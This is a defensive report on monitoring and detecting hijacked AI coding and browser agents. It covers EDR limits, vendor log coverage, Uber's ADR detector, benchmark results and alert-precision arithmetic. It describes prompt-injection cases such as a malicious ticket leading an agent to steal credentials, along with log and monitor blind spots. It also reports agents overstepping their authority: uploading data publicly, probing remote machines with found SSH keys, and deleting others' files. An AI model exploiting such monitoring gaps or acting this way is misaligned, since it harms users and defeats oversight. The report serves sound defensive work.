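The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that used skills with the malicious instruction, and the rules caught 14 of those 18. They raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, 25 of which used skills without the instruction. The rules worked without the user's request or the text of the skill. They also covered what the script did after it started, which the agent's log would not have shown.

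All four misses came from one task, in which the script altered the project's local Git settings. That change stayed inside the workspace and involved no outside connection, so it broke no rule. It would have caused harm only if the agent had later sent code to the wrong place.

A developer's laptop is a harder setting than this experiment, where the virtual machine contained one agent doing one known task and the researchers could list in advance which addresses the task needed. The experiment had no false alarms in 32 runs, but the runs repeated only five tasks, and the true rate could still be as high as about 9% (the one-sided 95% limit). Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so a false alarm in 1% of them would produce more than 100 alerts a day.

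Limits on what an agent can do avoid much of this problem, because they don't require anyone to recognise an attack. One such limit blocks the agent from reading the credentials file. Another lets the laptop connect only to approved addresses, so the stranger's server receives nothing. These limits also work when there is no attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site to get a link that its browser tool could cite. An injection filter would have had nothing to block, but a limit on outbound connections could have stopped the upload.

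Zaitsev's untrusted server is an easy example, however, because a policy can block it without the context that Li and colleagues say EDR lacks. An agent that posts private data to an approved service, or makes a harmful change to code it is supposed to edit, may take only permitted actions. Stricter permissions could prevent some of this harm, but they would also prevent some legitimate work. Defenders need the missing context to identify these harmful actions and to trace an attack back to the ticket that caused it.

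### Who calls EDR blind

The strongest claims about EDR's limits come from companies selling additional protection. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) describes a "structural blind spot" but reports no test in which EDR missed an attack. It recommends "Agentic Endpoint Security", which the company is adding to its Cortex platform.

SecurityInfoWatch's *7 Blind Spots AI Agents Create for Security Teams* follows a similar pattern. Its author, Brad LaPorte, is chief marketing officer of the security company Morphisec. LaPorte criticizes EDR, SIEM, DLP, network and identity tools, then recommends products that rearrange a computer's memory so that malicious code can't find what it needs. That may stop some malware, but it would not obviously stop an agent from opening a credentials file in the normal way. LaPorte also proposes listing the agents on each computer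 and restricting what they may do, which is more relevant to the ticket.

CrowdStrike's marketing is mixed on whether ordinary EDR records are enough to detect a hijacked agent. It calls the endpoint the only place with "complete execution visibility", but describes agents' behaviour there as indistinguishable from legitimate activity. CrowdStrike has an interest in the view that ordinary records are not enough, because the same text promotes Falcon Guardian, a product that adds monitoring of prompts and agents to what its sensor already collects.

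VentureBeat, which doesn't sell a security product, also overstates the case in places. It reports an attack by Mitiga Labs in which a malicious package changes an MCP server's address in Claude Code's configuration file. VentureBeat counts this as a blind spot because EDR treats the change as normal and web application firewalls don't detect it. But those firewalls protect websites from incoming requests and aren't meant to detect changes to files on a laptop. VentureBeat recommends detecting the change with a file integrity monitor, a conventional tool that reports changes to chosen files, so the gap was at least partly in how organisations had set up their tools.

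### Finding an agent and judging what it did

An organisation has to know that an agent exists before it can examine the agent's actions. Employees install agents without approval, and some write their own in a few dozen lines of code. Canale and Soulis published a study of this problem in November 2026, together with Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for unsanctioned agents on Windows computers.

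They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β covers behaviour, such as which processes start others and when they connect to the network, and the other part, ι, covers identity, such as the name of the program and of the service it contacts. If an agent a and an ordinary script b behave identically, but b contacts a package index instead of a language model, then β(a) = β(b). A detector that uses only β must classify both the same way, so it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. Canale and Soulis call such pairs "behavioural twins". They accept that a more sophisticated detector might find differences in timing that their simple rules ignore.

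Agent Detector therefore checks both behaviour and identity. It looks for programs connected to a known model service and checks whether they also run shell commands. It also uses evidence from installed software, configuration files and Windows' record of recently used programs. Its catalogue contains 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. In normal use it scans once an hour, never reads prompts or conversations, and blocks nothing. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

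The authors tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins. They compared it with a detector that looked only for known program names and with two behaviour-based rules. The table gives the majority result over five runs with an ordinary user's permissions.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
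| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor, the Windows desktop program and a real copy of Claude Code.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator permissions it found 11 of the 12. They had also corrected the program after seeing earlier results from the same tests. Each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was freshest. In a separate experiment, only 15 of 40 scans detected an agent that connected intermittently. The program also missed an agent that had finished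 before the scan, one in a Linux environment that Windows runs separately, and one whose route to its model was not in the catalogue. The study does show that identifying the service helps to separate agents from similar programs, but it is too small to show how well the detector would work across a company.

Agent Detector would help little with the ticket. If the developer used Claude Code, it would report Claude Code as active whether the agent was summarising the ticket or stealing the credentials. If the company had approved Claude Code, it would raise no warning in either case. The twin argument applies even more strongly here. A hijacked session and an ordinary one can involve the same agent, the same model service and the same kinds of action, so β and ι may both match. An unfamiliar destination might still reveal the attack, but if the data went to an approved service, the only difference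 might be what the user had asked for and what the agent had read.

Commercial discovery tools have the same limitation. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports CrowdStrike's claim that one large company found 18,000 agents on its computers after approving only 300. The figure comes from a keynote introducing Falcon Guardian, and such totals depend heavily on what counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender, for example, counts each combination of user, device and type of agent. The count also doesn't show whether any of these agents, approved or not, has ever opened a file that its user didn't ask for.

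## What do the agents' own logs record?

An agent's harness handles every prompt, tool call and result, so it is well placed to record what EDR and the other conventional tools miss. Claude Code and Codex can leave logs on the developer's machine, in a system that the organisation runs, and on the vendor's servers. An investigator looking into the ticket might find the whole conversation in one of these places, or only a list of tool names and sizes, depending largely on settings that are off by default.

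### Where the logs are

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session in the developer's home directory. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, it deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Codex also keeps logs on the user's machine, along with a history file if the user has enabled one, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

Uber's monitoring system draws on local logs like these, but an agent with the developer's full permissions can change or delete them. And if the company learned of the stolen credentials six weeks later, Claude Code would probably have deleted the transcript already.

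Both agents can also export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements between systems. The organisation chooses the destination, which can be a SIEM. Companies that use this export should configure it centrally. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's reference, a project's own settings file, which a stranger may have written, can switch off Claude Code's log export.

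A hijacked agent would find it harder to alter the vendor's copy of the logs. Anthropic captures Claude Code sessions as their requests reach its servers, and Claude Enterprise customers can retrieve the transcripts through its Compliance API. In December 2025, OpenAI added Codex usage logs to a similar service, its Compliance Logs Platform, and described the platform's log files as immutable.

The table compares the exported and vendor-held logs, using Anthropic's monitoring reference and *Compliance API FAQ* for Claude, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* and *Governance* for Codex. It covers only these three products. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and the browser agents from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google may log more or less.

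| Log | Documentation date | Events recorded | On by default? | Where it is kept | Can it go to a SIEM? | How long it lasts | What the vendor leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, exported events | 10 October 2026 | Prompts, responses, tool calls, approvals, changes of permission mode, MCP connections, plugins and skills | No | A system the organisation chooses | Yes | As long as that system keeps it | The text of prompts and responses, and tool arguments, unless someone turns them on |
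| Claude Code, Compliance API | 29 October 2026 | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | No, an owner must enable the API | Anthropic's servers | Yes, through the API | 30 days for organisations with HIPAA (health privacy) readiness; the FAQ gives no general period | Sessions using an API key, another company's cloud or Claude Code's own cloud; the model's reasoning; tool definitions; images |
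| Claude in Chrome, Compliance API (beta) | 29 October 2026 | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | No, an owner must enable the API | Anthropic's servers | Yes, through the API | The FAQ gives no period | All sessions of organisations with HIPAA readiness; reasoning; tool definitions; images |
| Codex, exported events | May 2026 | Prompts, approvals, tool results, MCP use, and connections allowed or denied | No | A system the organisation chooses | Yes | As long as that system keeps it | The text of prompts, unless someone turns it on |
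| Codex, compliance logs | June 2026 | Prompts, responses, user, time, model and token usage | Available to Enterprise and Edu customers | OpenAI's platform | Yes | *Governance* gives no period | Lines of code, acceptance rates and measures of code quality |

A session can take place without leaving a transcript in Anthropic's Compliance API, so a missing transcript does not prove that there was no session. Claude Code sessions leave no transcript there if the developer signs in with an API key or uses Amazon Bedrock. For organisations on the Claude Platform, through which Anthropic sells access to its models, Anthropic says the Compliance API covers logins and changes to settings but not interactions with the model. It also does not recover anything from before the organisation enabled it.

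The names of these features can also mislead. Claude's administrators can download an "audit log", which Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes as a spreadsheet file of organisation events, with no chat, file or project content.

Coverage changes quickly, so administrators should check it again before relying on it. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* introduced the Claude Code transcripts as a beta, and the newer FAQ lists them as stable. OpenAI's *Governance* does not list tool calls among the Codex data that customers can export, but Elastic, whose software imports OpenAI's logs, does. OpenAI may have added them since June, or its list may be incomplete.

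Where an agent runs also affects which logs record its activity. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that Codex's cloud tasks and GitHub code reviews send no telemetry from the user's device, so a company that collects only events exported from laptops would miss them.

### Content left out for privacy

The middle column shows roughly what the log would contain in the harmful version of the ticket, where the agent sends the credentials to the stranger. In this example, the company has turned on Claude Code's event export but none of the options that add content.

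| Step | Default export | With the content options on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a summary | The length of the prompt | Its text |
| The agent fetches the ticket through MCP | A call to an unnamed MCP tool, whether it worked, and the size of the result | The server, the tool, the arguments and the ticket's text |
| The agent opens the credentials file | A successful call to the file-reading tool | The file's path and contents |
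| The agent sends the contents out with a shell command | A successful call to the shell tool | The full command |
| The agent writes the summary | The length of the summary | Its text |

The entries in the middle column all look normal, and a request to fix a failing login could have produced much the same ones. The default export may even contain less than the EDR record, which would probably include the shell command and the outside address.

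The data in the right-hand column would expose the theft, but recording it takes several settings. Claude Code's ordinary events never include the ticket's text. It appears only in traces (a beta feature that groups activity under the prompt that started it) or in full copies of the requests to the model. Traces have included MCP results only since version 2.1.283. By default, they cut long results at 60 KB, and they leave out the results of failed calls.

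Keeping content out of the log by default helps protect secrets. With every option on, the log of this session would hold a second copy of the stolen credentials, and anyone who could search the company's SIEM might be able to read them. Anthropic advises companies to turn on tool details only if the receiving system is approved to hold such material.

OpenAI pairs the logs from its own use of Codex with endpoint alerts. When EDR flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent examines the original request, tool activity, approvals and network decisions, and the security team reviews its analysis. OpenAI's published sample configuration turns on prompt logging, which is off by default. A company that kept the default would have the same alert and list of tool calls, but not the original request to compare them with.

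### What an approval entry contains

For each decision about a tool call, Claude Code logs the tool's name, whether the call went ahead and where the decision came from. A user's one-time "Yes" and a user's "No" each have their own label.

The label "config" is much less informative because it covers several cases and the entry does not show which one applied. These cases are company policy, rules in the project's settings, the current permission mode, tools that the harness treats as safe, and calls that an earlier approval already allows. Claude Code also uses the label when the request for permission fails for technical reasons.

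If an attacker loosened a project's permission rules, much as in the Copilot flaw, the resulting calls would carry the same label as calls the company had deliberately allowed. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode, with the old and new modes. That entry would reveal a switch to bypass mode, but probably not a new rule that allowed one command.

When tool details are turned on, the entry also contains the command that needed approval. None of the documented fields contains the dialog the user saw, so an investigator can't check whether the dialog showed the whole command. The executed command may also differ from the approved one, because the permission step can rewrite a call before it runs.

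Codex may have a similar gap. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an approval event with a verdict (approved, denied or aborted) and the verdict's source. The article is from an independent blog, so it's weaker evidence than a full event reference from OpenAI would be.

For a browser agent, an investigator may also need to know which program started a task. Manifold, for example, forged tasks in Claude's Chrome extension. The Compliance API's session data identifies the account's owner, the product and the time, but the FAQ lists nothing that would identify the program that submitted a prompt. A forged task would probably appear in the transcript as if the user had written it.

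### No record of who wrote the text

Claude Code's reference uses the word "provenance" for tools rather than content. One field shows whether a tool is built in or comes from an MCP server, and another can name the MCP server whose result the model was processing. For the ticket, an investigator could learn that some text came from the issue tracker's server, which returns tickets from both colleagues and strangers, but neither field identifies the author. The investigator would have to check the tracker, and by then someone might have edited or deleted the ticket.

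Anthropic's compliance transcripts have other gaps that could hide known attacks. They do not distinguish a skill's text from other user text, so instructions in a hostile skill could look like a request from the developer. They omit tool definitions, where an attacker would put a poisoned description. They replace images with placeholders, so they would not preserve an instruction hidden in a screenshot.

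Plugin4Shell, which could let unreviewed code run even when a plugin was pinned to a reviewed version, would be hard to spot in the exported events. When a session starts, Claude Code logs each plugin with a hash of its name and marketplace, not its code. The version number, when logged, comes from the plugin's own description file. An attacker who replaced the code but kept the name and version would leave the log entry unchanged.

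Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, explain why one missing field can matter more than thousands of recorded events. Let π be a rule that an auditor wants to check and L the log. The check has three possible results:

π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥}

The symbol ⊥ means that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a rule was broken. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the result is always ⊥, no matter how many events are logged. For example, a company might forbid its agents to contact a new address after reading text written by an outsider. Claude Code's most detailed log could show that the agent read the text and connected to the address, but it doesn't record who wrote the text, so nobody could tell from the log alone whether the agent had broken the rule.

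Nian and colleagues find similar weaknesses in existing tools for tracing agents. Their traces rarely show retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate stages, and they record what each step did but not what it relied on. Suppose a policy blocks an email, and the agent rewrites it, gets a person's approval and sends it. A log showing only the sent email would leave out the earlier refusal.

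### What a git history leaves out

A company without session logs still has its projects' git histories. Git stores each commit, a saved set of changes, with an author, a date and a message. Kainan and Hershman argue in *Agentic process evidence* (October 2026) that this record suits human authors but not agents. It shows what changed, but not which agent made the change, which model and tools it used, or whether anyone was accountable for the result.

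A reviewer can ask a person months later why they made a change, but an agent's session ends, and running the same request again may take a different path. An injection, an unapproved model or a skipped approval can affect a change without leaving a mark in the code. A developer can name the agent in the commit message, but git does not check whether the message is true. When an agent steals credentials without changing any code, as in the ticket example, the git history has no entry for it.

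Both authors work at JFrog, which sells systems for storing and distributing software, and their proposed remedy needs a registry to hold the evidence. That commercial interest doesn't undermine their account of git, which anyone can check by looking at a commit. They are less convincing when they suggest that existing tools provide no link between a session and the commit it produced. Since version 2.1.269, Claude Code can log the identifier of a commit the agent makes, if tool details are turned on. An investigator with a suspicious commit could search the logs for its identifier and find the session.

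But the link is easy to lose. Claude Code logs the identifier only when the agent runs the commit command, so it logs no identifier when a developer reviews the agent's work and commits it by hand. Developers also often combine or reorder commits before sharing them, which gives them new identifiers.

Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement for each commit that lists the sessions behind it and includes a fingerprint of each session's log. The logs and the signing key would stay outside the agent's reach. They describe the components but do not report a working system. They acknowledge that the signature would show who signed the statement and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the statement was true or complete. A session that the collector never captured would be missing from the statement.

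### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers what developers published about 30 agents up to the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues checked eight safety fields for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240. The share of empty fields was 60% for browser agents, 66% for enterprise agents and 44% for chat products with agentic tools. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. They found no agent-specific safety evaluation and no third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet.

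Those fields include safety testing and guardrails, so the 135 is not a count of missing logs. Other findings relate more directly to logging. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. These figures mostly describe what a user can see while the product runs. An administrator may be able to export more, or the traces may disappear when the session ends.

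The index relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and only four of the 30 agents' developers gave substantive comments. An empty field may therefore mean that a developer has a safeguard it hasn't described. The index also left out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

It also found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Without these, a website's visitor logs are less help in showing whether a person or an agent submitted a form. Six agents identified themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so a site could verify that a request came from it.

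### What a security scan can show about logging

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) cites a scan of six open-source projects that produced 617 security findings. The scanner, Agent Audit, examines source code without running it. The projects included the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as well as research software such as Generative Agents, a simulation of people in a small town. The scanner rated 269 findings as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept the model's output without checking it.

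The authors present this as a sign that basic requirements for auditing are widely unmet, but acknowledge that the findings are "security measurements, not direct auditability metrics". They reason that an agent with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That may be true of some flaws, such as one that lets an attacker run commands and alter the log.

But the number of flaws is a poor guide to the quality of the logs. An agent could have dozens of unsafe tools and still record every prompt and approval. The scan also can't show whether an administrator turned logging on, how long the records are kept or what was logged in a real session. It did not cover Claude Code or Codex, so its results don't apply directly to the logs in the table above.

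A scan could be designed to find places where a record would be missing. Nian and colleagues suggest looking for a tool that sends email without writing a log entry, or a skill with no fixed version. Only a test run, though, would show what the agent actually records.

The evidence that better logging is practical is more direct. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call before it runs and writes a signed record of the arguments, the output and the decision. Each record is linked to the one before it, so later changes are detectable. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

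Testing Aegis on 48 chosen attacks provides little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who adapts, but the timing result suggests that speed is not a good reason to go without signed logs. Signed logs still raise privacy concerns and require storage. They also identify the program that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of requests that led to it.

The paper also reports a way to recover some information when logs are missing. Each agent's text carries a hidden statistical pattern, and someone with the right key can use it to work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it still scored 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution, while other methods scored at most about 4%. The method requires the company to have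 built the pattern into its agents beforehand, and a ticket written by a stranger would not carry it.

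## How well does detection built for agents work?

Agents at a large company can produce far more full session logs than its analysts could read. Uber's monitoring system, ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), automates most of that reading. Li and colleagues report that Uber ran it for more than ten months on more than 7,200 computers, covering over 10,000 sessions a day.

### A sensor on the computer or a gateway on the network

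ADR's sensor is a small program on each employee's computer. Once an hour, it reads the files in which agents such as Cursor and Claude Code store their sessions, and it puts the steps of each session back in order. It collects:

- the user's requests
- the agent's reasoning text, in which the model works out what to do next
- tool calls, with their arguments and results
- the computer's setup, including its MCP servers and installed software packages

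In the ticket example, this record could include the developer's request, the ticket's text, the call that opened the credentials file and the command that sent the file's contents away. EDR would lack the request and the ticket's text.

Uber considered a gateway as an alternative, which would have been easier to build and could have blocked requests as well as recorded them. But Li and colleagues found that it would require changes to the agents' software, would not work with streamed responses, and would miss the computer's setup.

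The sensor avoids these problems but needs separate code for each product's files. The documentation for the public version, Uber's *ADR Sensor*, lists six products, including Codex and the Warp terminal. The sensor also can't recover a session that the agent never saved or that someone deleted before the hourly run.

### How the detector works

A language model first screens every session and closes only those that look clearly harmless. A second model investigates the rest and can consult the source code of an MCP tool, a collection of known attack techniques and the company's security policies.

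The published tests used GPT-4o for screening and Claude Sonnet 4 for investigation, so current models might do better. Screening alone resolved 40.7% of the benchmark's tasks, in an average of 2.3 seconds each. A full investigation took 29.7 seconds. The average cost was $0.024 per task, or about $240 for 10,000 sessions.

Before deployment, another program, the Explorer, generates variations on known attacks and tries them in a sandbox. It adds the most successful ones to the collection of techniques that the second model consults.

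### The benchmark results

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, from Uber's experience, published incidents and earlier tests. It has 260 harmless tasks and 42 malicious ones, some of which violate company policy. They also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The table compares ADR with two academic detectors, ALRPHFS and GuardAgent, and with Meta's LlamaFirewall.

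| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best on both benchmarks, but it missed a third of the attacks on its own. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, varied widely by type:

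| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Initial access and execution, such as indirect prompt injection | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse, where an agent misuses access it already has | 1 of 5 |
| Security control bypass, such as a malicious tool that replaces a trusted one | 5 of 5 |
| Manipulation of reasoning or data | 5 of 9 |
| Operational impact, such as exhausting a system's resources | 4 of 4 |

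The poor result for permission abuse is worrying because this category covers many confused deputy attacks, such as the one where a GitHub issue led an agent to access private repositories. However, five tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from under 1% to 72%.

Some of the misses came from the screening stage. Li and colleagues designed it to forward anything doubtful for investigation, yet recall rose from 66.7% to 80.5% when they removed it and investigated every task. This also produced two false alarms and raised the cost by 29%. Access to tools' source code helped the investigating model considerably, but access to company policies made almost no difference.

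Most of the paper's authors worked at Uber, and the benchmark may favour their system, ADR. Its collection of attack techniques uses the same 17 categories as the benchmark, so the detector had guidance on the kinds of attack it would face. Uber has published the sensor, detector and benchmark, so others can repeat the test. Li and colleagues say the public release omits the Explorer and the part of ADR that blocks actions.

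ADR's perfect recall on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined recorded AgentDojo sessions from five models. At least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the sessions without an attack. A detector that reads tool results, as ADR does, might therefore score well by recognising the benchmark's wording. Abbasi and colleagues also trained several detectors on another benchmark and found that none did better than chance on AgentDojo. ADR uses general-purpose models and fixed prompts, which may help it avoid that problem.

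### How many alerts would be false?

LlamaFirewall raised false alarms on 40 of 260 harmless tasks, a rate of 15.4%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 1,500 false alerts. ADR raised none in 260, but its true rate could still be near 1%. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 260 independent tasks is (1 − f)²⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1.1%.

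The share of alerts that are correct, called precision, also depends on how common attacks are:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of sessions that attackers have hijacked, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that attackers hijack 10 of the 10,000 sessions, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Detector | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
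|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall, as measured | 15.4% | 1.9 | 1,537 | 0.1% |
| ADR, at the upper limit | 1.1% | 6.7 | 114 | 5.5% |
| ADR, if the rate were 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.7 | 10 | 40% |

Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would leave most alerts false. This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. One in seven ADR-Bench tasks is malicious, and in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets.

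They also tested AlignmentCheck, a LlamaFirewall component that asks a model whether each action serves the user's goal. With an open model on AgentDojo, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one alert in ten would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-alarm rate fell to 3.8%, and 32% of alerts would be correct at the same hijacking rate.

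These calculations cannot predict how many alerts a particular company would get, because benchmark tasks differ from production sessions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write some of their harmless tasks, and real sessions can be longer and more unusual. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult.

### What happened at Uber

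Analysts at Uber reviewed the sessions that ADR flagged. They judged 34% of the alerts to be true and 17% to be true but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The other 49% were false, many of them in sessions with a lot of material, such as the analysis of a large codebase.

Li and colleagues say that many of the "false" alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts then cleared. That explains some of the gap between the benchmark and deployment, but each referral still took an analyst's time. The paper doesn't give the total number of alerts, so nobody outside Uber can calculate the false-alarm rate per session. It also doesn't report recall in deployment, because measuring it would require checking sessions ADR had not flagged.

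The true alerts also provide little evidence about hijacking. They most often concerned credentials that a person or agent had shared outside the company. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production" and recommend no action on it for now. That fits the low counts in surveys of web pages and GitHub, although a detector that missed injections would also make them look rare.

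The slides also describe harm without an attacker. An agent that couldn't log in because of an expired certificate exposed credentials, found SSH keys and began exploring remote development machines, when it should have asked the user to log in again. EDR raised alerts in this case, which supports the argument that conventional tools can catch conspicuous sequences of actions.

Uber's use of agents has since grown, but its figures differ. The 2026 slides list more than 200,000 sessions a day, while State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) reports that Uber's chief technology officer put the number at more than 50,000. At 200,000 sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 200 false alerts daily.

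### Blocking an action before it happens

Because the sensor runs hourly, ADR would collect evidence of a theft half an hour after it happened, on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. There were also too many credential alerts for people to review.

Uber responded with a hook, a script that runs at a set point in the agent's loop and can inspect, change or block what passes through it. Uber's hook checks each prompt in Cursor and Claude Code for known credential formats, and for strings random enough to be keys, before the agent receives it. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it raised 206 correct flags and six wrong ones, a precision of 97.2%.

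That result doesn't show how many credentials the hook missed. The hook also might not stop the theft in the ticket example, because the developer's prompt contained no credential and the agent found the credentials later, in a file. Li and colleagues say that such checks fail when a defender has to understand what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

Hooks can fail without anyone noticing. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used Cursor's hooks to record agents' actions on more than 1,100 machines. During the rollout, Elastic's management software showed the installation as successful on every machine while the hooks recorded nothing, because Cursor loads them only when it restarts. By default, Cursor also lets an action proceed if its hook crashes, and a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks. Elastic sells the software that stores these records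 but had little reason to invent these problems.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model instead of fixed patterns to decide whether to block a tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its two-stage classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

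The classifier's 0.4% rate is per call and ADR's is per session, so the two can't be compared directly. ADR-Bench tasks averaged 28.5 tool calls. If the classifier checked every call and its errors were independent, about 11% of sessions of that length would contain at least one wrong block. Wrong blocks are easier to tolerate than false ADR alerts, because the agent can usually try another approach after a block, while a false alert takes up an analyst's time.

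Asking employees to approve each action is a poor substitute for detection. Uber found that some employees approved more than 50 actions in a session, while others used modes that skip approval. In an Anthropic study, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts.

### What a session record can miss

Even a complete record of the user's request may not show whether an action was allowed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved the action.

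Across all the tasks, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope. But 132 of those actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the checkers had no access to them. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Without the rules, stronger models and extra context did not reliably help. A detector that compares actions with the user's request, as ADR does, probably has the same difficulty with vague requests.

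The agent's reasoning text doesn't necessarily fill this gap, since a model may not accurately state what caused its action. Anthropic hides this text from its classifier because an agent might justify a bad action persuasively, and hides tool results because they could contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at spotting actions the user had not authorised. ADR reads both, which gives an investigator more evidence but also exposes the detector to misleading text.

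The record can also omit what happens inside a tool. An MCP server might return the expected answer while its code reads a credentials file and sends the contents elsewhere. The session would show only a normal call and result. ADR can inspect the tool's source code, but the running code may be different, as Plugin4Shell showed for plugins.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agent transcripts with system-call logs. They recorded both for 4,047 agent sessions, with the logs showing the calls that each agent's tools made to open files, start programs and use the network. Each source exposed some attacks that the other showed poorly, and detectors that used both generally did better. The sessions ran in isolated containers, where every system call clearly belonged to one agent. Matching calls to agents would be harder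 on a laptop, particularly for an agent built into an editor.

### The privacy cost

ADR's records are sensitive. The sensor's documented format includes the employee's username, the computer's name, the project's location, the whole conversation, and each tool's arguments and results. These records can contain source code, customer data and the credentials that ADR is supposed to protect. Uber also found that many sessions were for personal use, so the records may include details of employees' private lives.

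Uber keeps this data for 13 months, encrypts it in transit and limits access to security staff. It removes secrets automatically "where possible". Automatic removal works better on access keys than on confidential plans or remarks about colleagues. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

Elastic chose to have its hooks record commands, file paths and tool names, but not prompts, model responses or file contents. Before the rollout, it told employees what it would collect and who could see it, and it reports no objections to the basic idea. Commands can still contain secrets, and a list of them reveals a lot about how someone works, so Elastic restricts access to a small team.

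Without prompts, though, the credentials read in the ticket example would be hard to single out. Elastic found that agents typically open files of connection settings and passwords about four times a day on each machine.

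## What would an audit matrix have to record?

In May 2026, VentureBeat published an audit matrix for Claude, a table meant to help security teams find attacks that their existing tools miss. It drew on four findings that security companies had released on 6 and 7 May:

- Dragos, which protects industrial systems, found that an attacker had used Claude to look for a way into the control systems of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.
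- LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, the flaw that let any Chrome extension send commands to Claude in Chrome.
- Mitiga Labs showed that a malicious package could route Claude Code's MCP traffic through an attacker's server and collect access tokens, even after the victim replaced them.
- Adversa AI showed that the settings in a copied project could start MCP servers with the developer's full permissions once the developer agreed to trust the folder.

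The matrix has one row for each finding, covering Claude's website and API, Claude in Chrome, Claude Code's MCP connections, and Claude Code's project settings. The columns give whom Claude trusted, why existing tools miss the attack, what to search for, and what to do about it.

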